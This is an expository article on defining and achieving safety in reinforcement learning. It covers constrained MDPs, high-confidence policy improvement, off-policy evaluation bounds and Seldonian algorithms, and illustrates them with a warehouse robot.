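# Defining safety for learning agents: performance thresholds and per-update constraints

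## Two meanings of "safe" for an agent that learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Safe reinforcement learning deals with settings where errors do damage, such as a robot that works among people or a program that recommends drug doses. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems that also require adequate performance, compliance with safety constraints, or both. These requirements may apply while the agent learns, once it is in use, or throughout.

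That definition doesn't specify what the agent must satisfy or when. On one reading, an agent is safe if it starts acting in a new way only after data have shown, with stated confidence, that the new way performs well enough. On the other, an agent is safe if certain limits hold throughout learning, at every change to its behaviour or even at every action. Researchers have developed different methods for the two readings, and a system can satisfy either one while failing the other.

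### The warehouse robot

Consider a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse. The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process. At each moment the robot is in a state s (its position, speed and load, and the positions of people and shelves nearby), takes an action a (speed up, turn, wait), and passes into a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. Each step yields a reward r(s, a), here 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses actions in each situation. Its expected return is the average total reward per run,

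J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where a run is one shift. Many papers also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. A separate signal c(s, a) records harm, here 1 for each collision, and its average total per run is the expected cost, J_C(π).

A learning algorithm uses experience to produce a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, and each change from one policy to the next is an update. Engineers can separate learning from use by training a warehouse robot in a test hall and freezing its policy before delivery. If the robot instead keeps learning on the warehouse floor, every policy in the sequence controls a real machine near people. The robot can also learn offline, from recorded shifts alone, and a new policy then does not control it until someone installs that policy.

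The model assumes that its probabilities stay the same from run to run. In the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) used a robot to show how this assumption can fail. Wear changes how the robot responds, and an analysis of data from before the wear does not account for the change. Thomas argued that some such assumption is still necessary, because past data can inform future decisions only if the future resembles the past.

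Subtracting five points from the reward for each collision would set an exchange rate between collisions and deliveries, so a policy that gained six deliveries for every extra collision would count as an improvement. A constrained Markov decision process keeps collisions separate from the reward and sets no exchange rate. The agent maximizes J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives a unified treatment of such problems, in which a single controller optimizes one objective and must keep others, such as delays and losses, within bounds.

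The constraint changes what the best policy looks like. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, explains that in an ordinary Markov decision process some deterministic policy is best from every starting point. With constraints, an acceptable policy may not exist, and the best one may have to randomize. Suppose the robot can work a fast aisle, with 60 deliveries and two collisions a shift, or a slow aisle, with 40 deliveries and no collisions. The limit d is an average of one collision a shift. A robot that always makes the same choice must take the slow aisle to meet the limit. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin before each shift also meets it, averaging 50 deliveries and one collision, although it collides twice on half of its shifts.

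### A threshold to pass before use

Thomas focused on applications where a policy is already in use. The motivating example was treating a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already follow a treatment policy, and a new one should count as safe only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, made the requirement exact. The user chooses a performance threshold, written here J_min, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm receives a set of recorded runs and returns either a policy or the answer "No Solution Found". The algorithm is safe if

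Pr( it returns a policy π with J(π) < J_min ) ≤ δ.

For the robot, J_min might be the 50 deliveries a shift that its current hand-written policy achieves, and δ might be 0.05. The probability is over the data. If the warehouse repeatedly recorded a new batch of a thousand shifts and ran the algorithm on each batch, in the long run at most one batch in twenty would lead to the release of a policy that averages fewer than 50 deliveries a shift. A threshold on harm has the same form, with J_C(π) > d in place of J(π) < J_min. A safety test, which is a statistical check on data set aside for it, determines whether the algorithm releases a policy or refuses to.

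Thomas showed that a policy released by such an algorithm is not necessarily good with 95% confidence. An algorithm that ignores the data, returns "No Solution Found" 95 times in 100, and otherwise returns any policy at all satisfies the definition whatever the threshold. If the threshold is 90 deliveries in a warehouse where no policy can exceed 70, every policy this algorithm releases is bad. The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including runs that return no policy, so an algorithm that never releases a policy is trivially safe. A useful method must also release good policies often, which the definition does not require.

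### Constraints that hold during learning

An update constraint requires every policy π_k in the learning sequence to keep its expected cost within a limit d, written J_C(π_k) ≤ d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imposes this constraint on every policy that the agent executes while learning, and stresses that it limits only the expected cost, so a single run may exceed d. Measuring an expected cost exactly would take infinitely many runs, so the paper's experiments estimate it at each stage of training by averaging a finite number of separate evaluation runs. Constrained policy optimization, a well-known algorithm from 2017, is designed to satisfy this kind of constraint.

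An action constraint is stricter in its timing because it applies at every step, during learning and in use. It requires every state-action pair (s_t, a_t) to lie in an allowed set. *Guardian* (2025) writes this as a rule g(s, a) that equals 1 if the action is permissible in that state and 0 if it is not. A policy is valid only if it gives zero probability to every action with g = 0. For example, the rule might forbid the robot from moving faster than walking pace within two metres of a person. A safety filter can enforce such a rule by replacing an impermissible action before it reaches the motors.

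*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraints now from the feasible set, the states from which the current policy will keep satisfying them. A heavily loaded robot moving at two metres a second, half a metre from a shelf, has not hit anything yet, but its brakes may be unable to stop it in time. The allowed set therefore has to leave out collision-free states from which a collision has become unavoidable.

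### Why neither definition implies the other

Suppose the robot learns freely on the warehouse floor for a month and hits the shelves 300 times. A safety test then approves its final policy as good for at least 50 deliveries a shift. This procedure can fully satisfy the threshold definition, which places no condition on the earlier policies. If the threshold covers only deliveries, it doesn't limit later collisions either. Offline learning avoids part of this problem, although someone still had to run a policy to gather the records. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count offline algorithms as inherently safe during training because the agent does not interact with the environment.

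A robot that never leaves its charging bay has an expected cost of zero at every update, and all its actions are permissible if standing still is. But it delivers nothing, so it misses any threshold above zero. A cost limit that is too tight can have a similar but weaker effect on a learner. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero may lead to poor reward.

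Update constraints and action constraints also differ. A limit of one expected collision per shift permits a collision on every shift, but a ban on all contact does not. Conversely, an agent can obey a speed rule at every step while its slow collisions add up to more than d. Satisfying the action constraint guarantees that the update constraint holds only if the allowed set excludes enough of the steps that add to J_C. For example, excluding all of them makes J_C zero.

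### Averages, high probability and certainty

Each definition can apply to the average run, to most runs or to every run. The robot's limits might read as follows.

| | On average | With high probability | With certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | 50 deliveries per shift on average | At least 50 deliveries on 95% of shifts | At least 50 deliveries on every shift |
| Update constraint, for every π_k | One collision per shift on average | At most one collision on 95% of shifts | Never more than one collision in a shift |
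| Action constraint | Expected harm at each step within a limit | No impermissible step on 95% of shifts | No impermissible step, ever |

A limit on average cost can permit rare disasters. Suppose policy A has exactly one light collision on every shift. Policy B has none on 99 shifts out of 100, but on the remaining one it wedges the robot into a rack, which the robot then strikes 100 times. Both policies have an expected cost of one collision per shift, so both meet a limit of d = 1. The other criteria distinguish between them. Only B meets a rule that at most 5% of shifts may include any collision, and only A meets a rule that no shift may ever include more than three.

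A policy with a higher expected return can have a much lower worst-case return. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximizes the average picks the first, but that policy's worst case is 44 + 2γ, while the second's is 310 + 2γ, the same as its average.

The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use this to replace a limit on the probability with a limit on the expected number. If the robot's expected number of collisions per shift is at most 0.05, the chance of any collision on a shift is at most 5%. The new limit can reject policies that meet the original one. Policy B has only a 1% chance of any collision on a shift, but it fails because its expected number of collisions is one.

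A limit on a run's total cost that must hold with certainty can also be turned into a limit on each action. Wachi and colleagues track the remaining budget, which is the limit minus the cost so far. The total stays within the limit if and only if no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. For example, if a robot may have three collisions in a shift and has had two, its next step may cause at most one.

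*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares two constraints on long-run average cost. One requires the average to stay within a limit with probability one, and the other limits its expected value. The two are equivalent in some classes of problem, but in many others they allow different policies. If a robot tosses its coin once, on the first day, and always uses the aisle the coin selects, its expected average is one collision a shift, but its actual average will be either two or zero.

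Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with probability one usually bring more safety but less reward. García and Fernández report a similar complaint about worst-case criteria, which give weight to severe events so rare that they may never occur. Certainty is also often unattainable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) defines the allowed states by bounds and obstacles, but keeps the system within them only with high probability, because observations are noisy, disturbances occur, and the learned model of the system's motion is uncertain.

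In the table, "with high probability" refers to chance events during a shift under a fixed policy, but the phrase can also refer to the data from which the algorithm chose the policy, as the failure probability δ does. Thomas's definition limits the probability that the algorithm releases a policy whose average return is too low, but it does not limit how bad a single shift may be. Similarly, the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that, with high probability over the course of learning, the expected cost stays within d for all the policies executed, though individual runs may still exceed d.

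### How surveys classify the methods

García and Fernández divided the methods known by 2015 into those that change what the agent optimizes and those that change how it explores. The first group includes worst-case, risk-weighted and constrained criteria. One constraint they list requires the expected return to stay above a minimum, which suits cases where a fairly good policy already exists and exploration must not make it too much worse. A looser version requires this only with a chosen probability, which is close to the definition that Thomas and colleagues adopted the same year.

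The survey observes that most methods that change the criterion aim to produce a safe final policy and do little to make exploration safe during learning. The methods that change exploration use a risk measure or outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. The survey makes a strong case for outside knowledge, since an agent that explores at random must enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. For example, a warehouse robot with no prior information about stairs would have to fall down them to learn that they are dangerous.

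Wachi and colleagues considered only constrained criteria and found seven common formulations. Four are based on expectations or the probability of a violation, and three must hold with probability one. The researchers also recorded when each method's guarantee applies. Of the 17 works they list in which an agent learns online under a limit on expected total cost, only one guarantees safety during training. The rest guarantee it after convergence or not at all. Of the eight works that impose a fixed limit on every step with certainty, seven guarantee safety during training. A likely reason is that a controller with a good enough model can check an action before taking it, whereas a policy's expected cost becomes clear only over many runs.

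## Estimating a new policy's performance from old data

A safety test has to evaluate a policy that has never controlled the robot, using a log of shifts the robot worked under a different policy. Averaging the deliveries in the log gives only the old policy's return. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's return, J(π), from the same log. High-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a lower bound on J(π) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The new policy can pass the test if this bound is at least J_min.

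### Reweighting the recorded runs

The basic method is importance sampling, which counts a recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it. Write π_b for the old policy. The probability of a run τ is a product of two sorts of factor: the probability that the policy chooses each action, and the probability that the warehouse responds with each next state. The warehouse responds in the same way whichever policy is in control, so its factors cancel when we divide one run probability by the other. What remains is the importance weight,

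w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

To estimate J(π), the analyst computes the ratio of action probabilities at each step of a recorded run, multiplies the ratios together, multiplies the result by the run's return R(τ), and averages over all n runs. This takes no model of the floor, the people or the motors. The estimate is unbiased because of a change-of-distribution identity:

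E[ w(τ) R(τ) ] under π_b = Σ Pr(τ | π_b) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) R(τ) = J(π).

Suppose the robot chooses once per shift between the fast aisle (60 deliveries) and the slow one (40). The old policy takes the fast aisle on 20% of shifts, and the new policy would take it on 50%. A fast shift has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a slow shift 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In a log of 20 fast and 80 slow shifts, the weighted average is (20 × 2.5 × 60 + 80 × 0.625 × 40)/100 = 50 deliveries, which is the new policy's true return. The unweighted average is 44.

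The identity fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never tried. If the old robot always used the slow aisle, every recorded shift has a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is 20 deliveries instead of 50. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proved in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) that when returns cannot be negative, such gaps can only lower the expected estimate. A lower bound on deliveries therefore stays valid, though it may be too low to be useful.

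Collisions need more care because underestimating them is dangerous. If only the fast aisle causes collisions, the log of slow shifts gives an estimated cost of zero for a policy that would average one collision a shift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule for rewards that can be negative, which is to shift and rescale them using a known lower limit, compute the bound, and transform it back. For the robot, this means scoring each shift by how far its collision count falls below a known maximum. Untried actions then count as the worst case, and a lower bound on the score gives an upper bound on J_C(π).

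### Why long runs are hard

The weight is a product of one ratio per decision, so small differences between the policies compound. A ratio of 1.2 at every step gives a weight of about 38 over 20 steps and about 83 million over 100. If the old policy can take every action the new one can, the average weight is still exactly 1, so many tiny weights must offset a few enormous ones.

Suppose a robot's old policy turns left or right with probability 0.5 at each junction, and its new policy turns left with probability 0.6. The ratio is then 1.2 for a left turn and 0.8 for a right turn, and the expected squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per junction. It is about 2.2 after 20 junctions, 50 after 100 and 10¹⁷ after 1,000. A typical shift with 1,000 junctions has a weight of about a billionth, so nearly every recorded shift adds almost nothing to the estimate. The true average depends on shifts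 so rare that an ordinary log will not contain one.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) points out that the variance of importance sampling generally grows exponentially with the length of the run. Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step reduces the variance slightly, since later actions cannot affect that reward. Researchers also shorten the runs. In mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, Jiang and Li made each action last four time steps, which cut a typical run from 400 decisions to 100.

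### From an estimate to a lower bound

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns, with the original returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let X̄ be their average and b the largest value that any of them could take. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

If the robot could run the new policy, b would be 1, and about 150 shifts would reduce the subtracted term to 0.1 at δ = 0.05. With importance weights, b can exceed a billion, and the same precision would then take more than 10²⁰ shifts.

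The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance V:

J(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1).

It divides b by roughly n instead of √n, which is a large improvement. But when b is a billion, the last term alone stays above 0.1 until the log holds more than 80 billion runs.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh removed b from the formula. They chose a threshold c and replaced each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Cutting off high values can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on J(π). Applying the Bernstein inequality to the truncated values gives

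J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1),

where V_Y is the sample variance of the Yᵢ. A large c inflates the last term, while a small c throws away much of the return. The proof also requires that c not depend on the data in the bound, so the method chooses c from one-twentieth of the runs and computes the bound from the rest.

A test of the bounds used 100,000 recorded runs of a 20-step mountain car task. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

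| Method | 95% lower bound | Range that the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 | The chosen threshold; the best was about 100 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 | Largest value observed, about 316 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Largest value possible, over a billion |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Largest value possible, over a billion |

The Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds are uninformative here because no scaled return is below zero. Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the sample, but it requires every run to come from the same old policy, so it can't be applied to a log that spans several versions of the robot's software.

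A second test showed how much data it takes to confirm a small improvement. Thomas and colleagues used records from a large company's website to build a simulator in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two classes of advertisement. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step run and the new one 0.086. They needed 2 million runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but 100 robots each working three shifts a day would need 18 years to log 2 million shifts. In a digital-marketing test in the dissertation, Thomas used a variant of the method that weights each reward separately and needed only 100,000 runs to obtain a lower bound above the old policy's click rate.

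### Tighter bounds that rest on approximations

Student's t-test and the bootstrap both give lower bounds without using b or c. The t-test treats the sample mean as normally distributed, which becomes reasonable as n grows. Its lower bound is X̄ − t·s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from a standard table. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the recorded values, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means.

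In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues measured how often each kind of 95% bound was wrong. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a skewed gamma distribution, computed the bounds, and repeated this 100,000 times. The exact truncated bound was never wrong, so it was far more conservative than a 5% error rate requires. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the sample grew. A bootstrap that corrects for skew stayed near 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the experiment with a million trials, the bootstrap's error rate slightly exceeded the 5% limit it was stated to guarantee.

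This test was mild, because the largest of 100,000 draws from that gamma distribution would usually be about seven times the mean. In the mountain-car data, the largest weighted return was more than 1,600 times the mean. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because they rely on a false but reasonable assumption. They also argue that if the environment is changing, the error from assuming normality may be minor by comparison.

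*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues for approximate bounds because exact bounds need too much data for robotics, and bootstrapping can reduce the amount needed by a factor of ten. Approximate methods often also replace the estimator. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a single recorded shift, the estimate equals that shift's deliveries, whatever the new policy is. As the log grows, the estimate moves from the old policy's return towards the new one's. Thomas cautions that if the new policy is worse than the old, the result may be a bound on the old policy's return. A bad policy could then pass a safety test because the old policy performed well.

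### Adding a model

Model-based evaluation uses the log to estimate how the warehouse responds to each action, then runs the new policy in the resulting simulation, so it needs no weights. This usually has low variance, but *Bootstrapping with Models* identifies two sources of bias. First, where the log lacks data on an action, the model must rely on an assumption. Second, if the true dynamics lie outside the class of models considered, the resulting error remains however much data is collected. Jiang and Li add that this second error generally cannot be measured from the data.

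Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. Working backwards from the end of a run, without discounting, it computes

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ρₜ is the ratio of action probabilities at step t, Q̂ is the model's predicted return after action aₜ, and V̂ is its predicted return for the new policy from state sₜ.

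In the aisle example, suppose a model predicts 58 deliveries for the fast aisle and 41 for the slow one, so its prediction for the new policy is 49.5. A recorded fast shift then contributes 49.5 + 2.5 × (60 − 58) = 54.5, and a slow shift contributes 49.5 + 0.625 × (40 − 41) ≈ 48.9. The average over the 20 fast and 80 slow shifts is still exactly 50. Plain importance sampling also gives 50, but it averages contributions of 150 and 25, so its estimate varies much more from one log to another.

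Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on mountain car, using 5,000 runs and four new policies that differed from the old one to varying degrees. When the data were divided well between fitting the model and correcting it, the estimator had a smaller error than plain or weighted importance sampling for all four policies. The estimator remains unbiased only if the data used for the correction were not also used to fit the model or choose the new policy.

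### What no unbiased estimator can avoid

Even a perfect model leaves some variance. Jiang and Li considered problems in which nothing is known about the structure of the environment, so that the state has to be the entire history of the run. They proved that the variance of any unbiased estimate from a single run is at least

Σₜ E[ (ρ₁ρ₂ … ρₜ₋₁)² · Varₜ(V(sₜ)) ],

where Varₜ measures the randomness in what the environment does next. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect model attains this limit. But the squared product of ratios is still there, so in a random environment the minimum variance can itself grow exponentially with the length of the run.

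*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the minimum variance grows only polynomially with the length of the run if we also assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, as the Markov model requires. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a formula that shows why in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. The large-sample variance of their model-based estimate depends on how often each policy reaches a given state and action at a given step, which gives one ratio per step instead of a product over all earlier steps. Data from two shifts that reach the same junction by different routes can then be combined to estimate what happens next. This requires the recorded state to be complete. If wet floors cause collisions and the log does not record which floors were wet, the two shifts may not be comparable.

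### Confidence bounds in 2025 and 2026

*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation into four families: model-based, direct (which learn the value function), importance sampling and doubly robust. Recent work has improved several of them, but every method still requires the policies to overlap.

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, found a lower bound for weighted returns that needs neither b nor a threshold c. Imagine a gambler who bets that J(π) is greater than some value ν. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction f of it on each recorded run, which multiplies the stake by Xᵢ/ν. After n runs the gambler's wealth is

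Wₙ(ν) = ∏ᵢ (1 − f + f Xᵢ/ν).

If J(π) equals ν, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, any ν for which the bets would have turned one unit into more than 20 is therefore too low to be a plausible value of J(π). The lower bound is the smallest ν not ruled out this way. The method averages the gambler's wealth over all possible fractions f, so the user has nothing to tune. For large n, the gap between the bound and J(π) shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the weighted returns divided by √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

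Ryu and colleagues used the bound to choose among 48 policies for single-decision problems, using three datasets at three sizes each. Compared with empirical Bernstein and another recent method, it was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in all nine cases. The bound also applies to longer runs, but the standard deviation then includes the exploding weights. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) addresses weighted rewards with even heavier tails. Its guarantees require only a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, so they can hold even when the variance is infinite.

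Another line of work supplements scarce records with synthetic runs from a generative model. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports an inventory-control problem where the new policy's true value was −429. Simply adding synthetic runs to the data gave a 95% interval that was only 55 wide and missed this value. The paper's method, DR-PPI, corrects the synthetic average with reweighted real runs. Its intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repetitions across four domains, but the inventory interval was 1,918 wide, hardly narrower than the 1,930 from importance sampling alone. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary doubly robust interval was more than 10³¹ wide for a true value of 1,976, because the learned value function was poor.

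Wang and colleagues model the environment by estimating its transition probabilities from the log. They then generate many artificial logs from that model and measure how much the performance estimate varies between them. They tested this method on a grid where the agent must walk past a cliff, with a penalty of 50 for falling off, and compared the method with a bootstrap that resamples whole recorded runs. Each result below comes from 100 repetitions of a nominal 95% interval.

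| Recorded runs | Model-based bootstrap: coverage and width | Whole-run bootstrap: coverage and width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72%, 687 | 93%, 944 |
| 100 | 86%, 96 | 99%, 67 |
| 200 | 88%, 5.6 | 94%, 5.6 |
| 500 | 95%, 3.5 | 93%, 3.5 |

As the theory predicts, the model-based intervals become reliable with enough data, but the theory does not give the amount needed. At 200 runs the interval is narrow but wrong about one time in eight. For a safety test, this is worse than an interval that is too wide, which at least leads the test to reject the policy.

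### How much data and how much overlap

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluating one policy requires the log to cover only the situations and actions that this policy would encounter, not everything the robot could do. Amortila and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider the right definition of coverage unsettled even when a policy's value is modelled as a simple linear function of features of the state. They propose a definition based on how the features evolve over time.

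As a rule of thumb, n runs weighted by importance sampling are about as informative as n / E[w²] runs of the new policy. For the robot that turns left slightly more often, 1,000 recorded shifts are equivalent to about 450 shifts under the new policy if each shift has 20 junctions, about 20 if each has 100, and essentially none if each has 1,000. Only decisions on which the policies differ affect the weights, because the ratio is 1 everywhere else. A new policy that changes the robot's behaviour at 20 junctions and copies the old policy in its other 980 decisions is therefore as easy to evaluate as one that makes only 20 decisions.

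The old policy must also have varied its actions. If a hand-written policy always turns left at a junction, its data provide no evidence about turning right there. Engineers who plan to evaluate new policies later can make the old one randomize slightly, where that is safe, and log the probability of every action. These probabilities can be estimated afterwards, but this is risky. Mandyam and colleagues tested the effect of errors with an old policy that chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. When they misstated ten of the probabilities by 0.01, the coverage of DR-PPI's 95% intervals fell from 96% to 90%. With errors of 0.02, it fell to 82%.

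## Testing a candidate policy before it is used

The confidence bounds described so far apply to a single policy, chosen without looking at the data that will test it. Engineers usually want to use the log of shifts to choose the new policy too. A search through thousands of policies then tends to pick one whose estimated return is too high by luck, and a bound computed from the same log repeats the error. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues avoided this by using one part of the log to choose a policy and the rest to test it.

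### Why testing two candidates can double the error

Suppose two candidate policies both fall short of J_min, and engineers test both on the whole log with δ = 0.05. Each test has up to a 5% chance of approving a bad policy. The procedure fails if either test is wrong, so its chance of failure can be as high as 2δ, or 10%. With twenty bad candidates, this upper bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

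One remedy is to test each of ℓ candidates with a failure probability of δ/ℓ. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within δ. A short list adds few runs. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to ln(1/δ), so with δ = 0.05, testing 100 candidates takes about 2.5 times as many runs as testing one. But the engineers must write the list before they look at the data, so this remedy does not suit a numerical search, which keeps adjusting a policy's parameters in response to the data.

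### One candidate, one test

Thomas and colleagues put one-fifth of the runs in a training set and four-fifths in a test set. The search uses only the training set, from which it makes two predictions for each policy π. Ĵ(π) is the policy's estimated return, from weighted importance sampling. L̂(π) is the lower bound that the later test is likely to produce, given the spread of the training runs and the number of runs in the test set. The search maximizes

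score(π) = Ĵ(π) if L̂(π) ≥ J_min, and L̂(π) otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 50 deliveries. Policy A has a predicted return of 60 and a predicted bound of 48, so its score is 48. Policy B has a predicted return of 55 and a predicted bound of 52, so its score is 55. The search selects B, which has a lower predicted return but is more likely to pass the test.

The algorithm tests only the winning policy. It computes the policy's actual lower bound from the test set and returns the policy if the bound is at least J_min. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test runs played no part in choosing the candidate, so whichever one the training set produces, a bad candidate passes the test with probability at most δ. A poor search therefore reduces improvement without reducing safety, which is a reason to put most of the data in the test set.

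With little training data, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that is predicted to pass the test easily but then fails it. Thomas and colleagues reduced this by searching only mixtures of the initial policy π₀ and a new one, (1 − λ)π₀ + λπ. If the robot's initial policy turns left 40% of the time and λ is 0.5, the mixture can turn left between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm sets λ by cross-validation, repeatedly running the search on most of the training set and scoring the result on the rest.

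### Results on three simulated problems

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a gridworld, where an agent crosses a 4 × 4 board and loses a point per step, and on versions of the mountain-car and digital-marketing problems from their evaluation tests. They set J_min to the estimated return of the initial policy and δ to 0.05.

With 50 recorded runs of mountain car, the exact truncated bound never led to a new policy in 100 trials. It produced improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when cross-validation was added. With 5,000 runs, the truncated bound, the t-test and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy.

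The researchers also repeated the procedure, using each released policy to collect the next batch of runs. After 200 mountain-car runs, the approximate bounds gave average returns of 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single search of 200 runs from the initial policy. The repeated version does better because runs from a good policy give tighter bounds on even better policies, though repetition also creates more chances to err. Across the three problems, the bootstrap confirmed improvements with as few as 50 runs. Conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm with a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement, made no changes to the gridworld policy within 1,400 runs.

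In digital marketing, 3,000 runs were enough even for the exact bound, compared with 2 million in the earlier marketing test. The data came from a different company, and the earlier test evaluated a single fixed policy that was only 12% better than the old policy. The later test involved a search for new policies, which could target larger improvements that are easier to confirm.

The method wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car, and never in the gridworld or digital marketing. But the marketing result comes from only ten trials, and a method that failed in one trial out of twenty would still make no errors in ten trials about 60% of the time.

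### Several harms at once: Seldonian algorithms

A warehouse operator may want to limit collisions and blocked aisles as well as protect deliveries. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to any number of requirements and to machine learning in general. They named these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

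The user states one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, g₁ to gₙ, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and a failure probability δᵢ for each. Given data D, the algorithm a must satisfy

Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i,

and it tries to maximize its main objective within these constraints. For the robot, g₁ could be J_C(π) − d with δ₁ = 0.01, and g₂ could be J_min − J(π) with δ₂ = 0.05. By the union bound, the chance that the algorithm releases a policy that violates either requirement is then at most 6%. The 2015 method is the special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a return below the threshold.

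In this framework, the algorithm's designer proves that the constraints hold for any measure in a broad class, and the user only has to recognize a collision in a log. The user does not need to know which policies cause collisions or how heavily to penalize them. Thomas and colleagues add that the framework does not give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered. For example, a policy that parks the robot in front of fire exits can pass every test if nobody listed blocked exits as a harm.

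*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the work, uses an artificial example to show why more data may not remove an unwanted behaviour. Applicants' aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a résumé score equals aptitude plus noise. The most accurate prediction of aptitude is two-thirds of the résumé score. It averages 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B, which is a third of a point too low for A and a third of a point too high for B. With more data, an algorithm that minimizes error only gets closer to this unequal rule.

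### Predicting grades and dosing insulin

The 2019 study found the same effect in records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms predicted the students' average grades over three semesters, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exams. Thomas and colleagues measured the difference between women and men in average prediction error. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) underpredicted women's grades relative to men's by 0.27 or 0.28 points. Three variants of a Seldonian algorithm, with a limit of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 and slightly larger squared errors. Ordinary regression with an added penalty for the gap also worked, but only with the right weight. The gap was 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 with a weight of 1.

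The reinforcement learning experiment used a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. Each run simulated one day, and the policy set the parameters of a calculator that tells a patient how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. The user required that a new policy not make low blood sugar more prevalent. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that violated this requirement, even though its reward already penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

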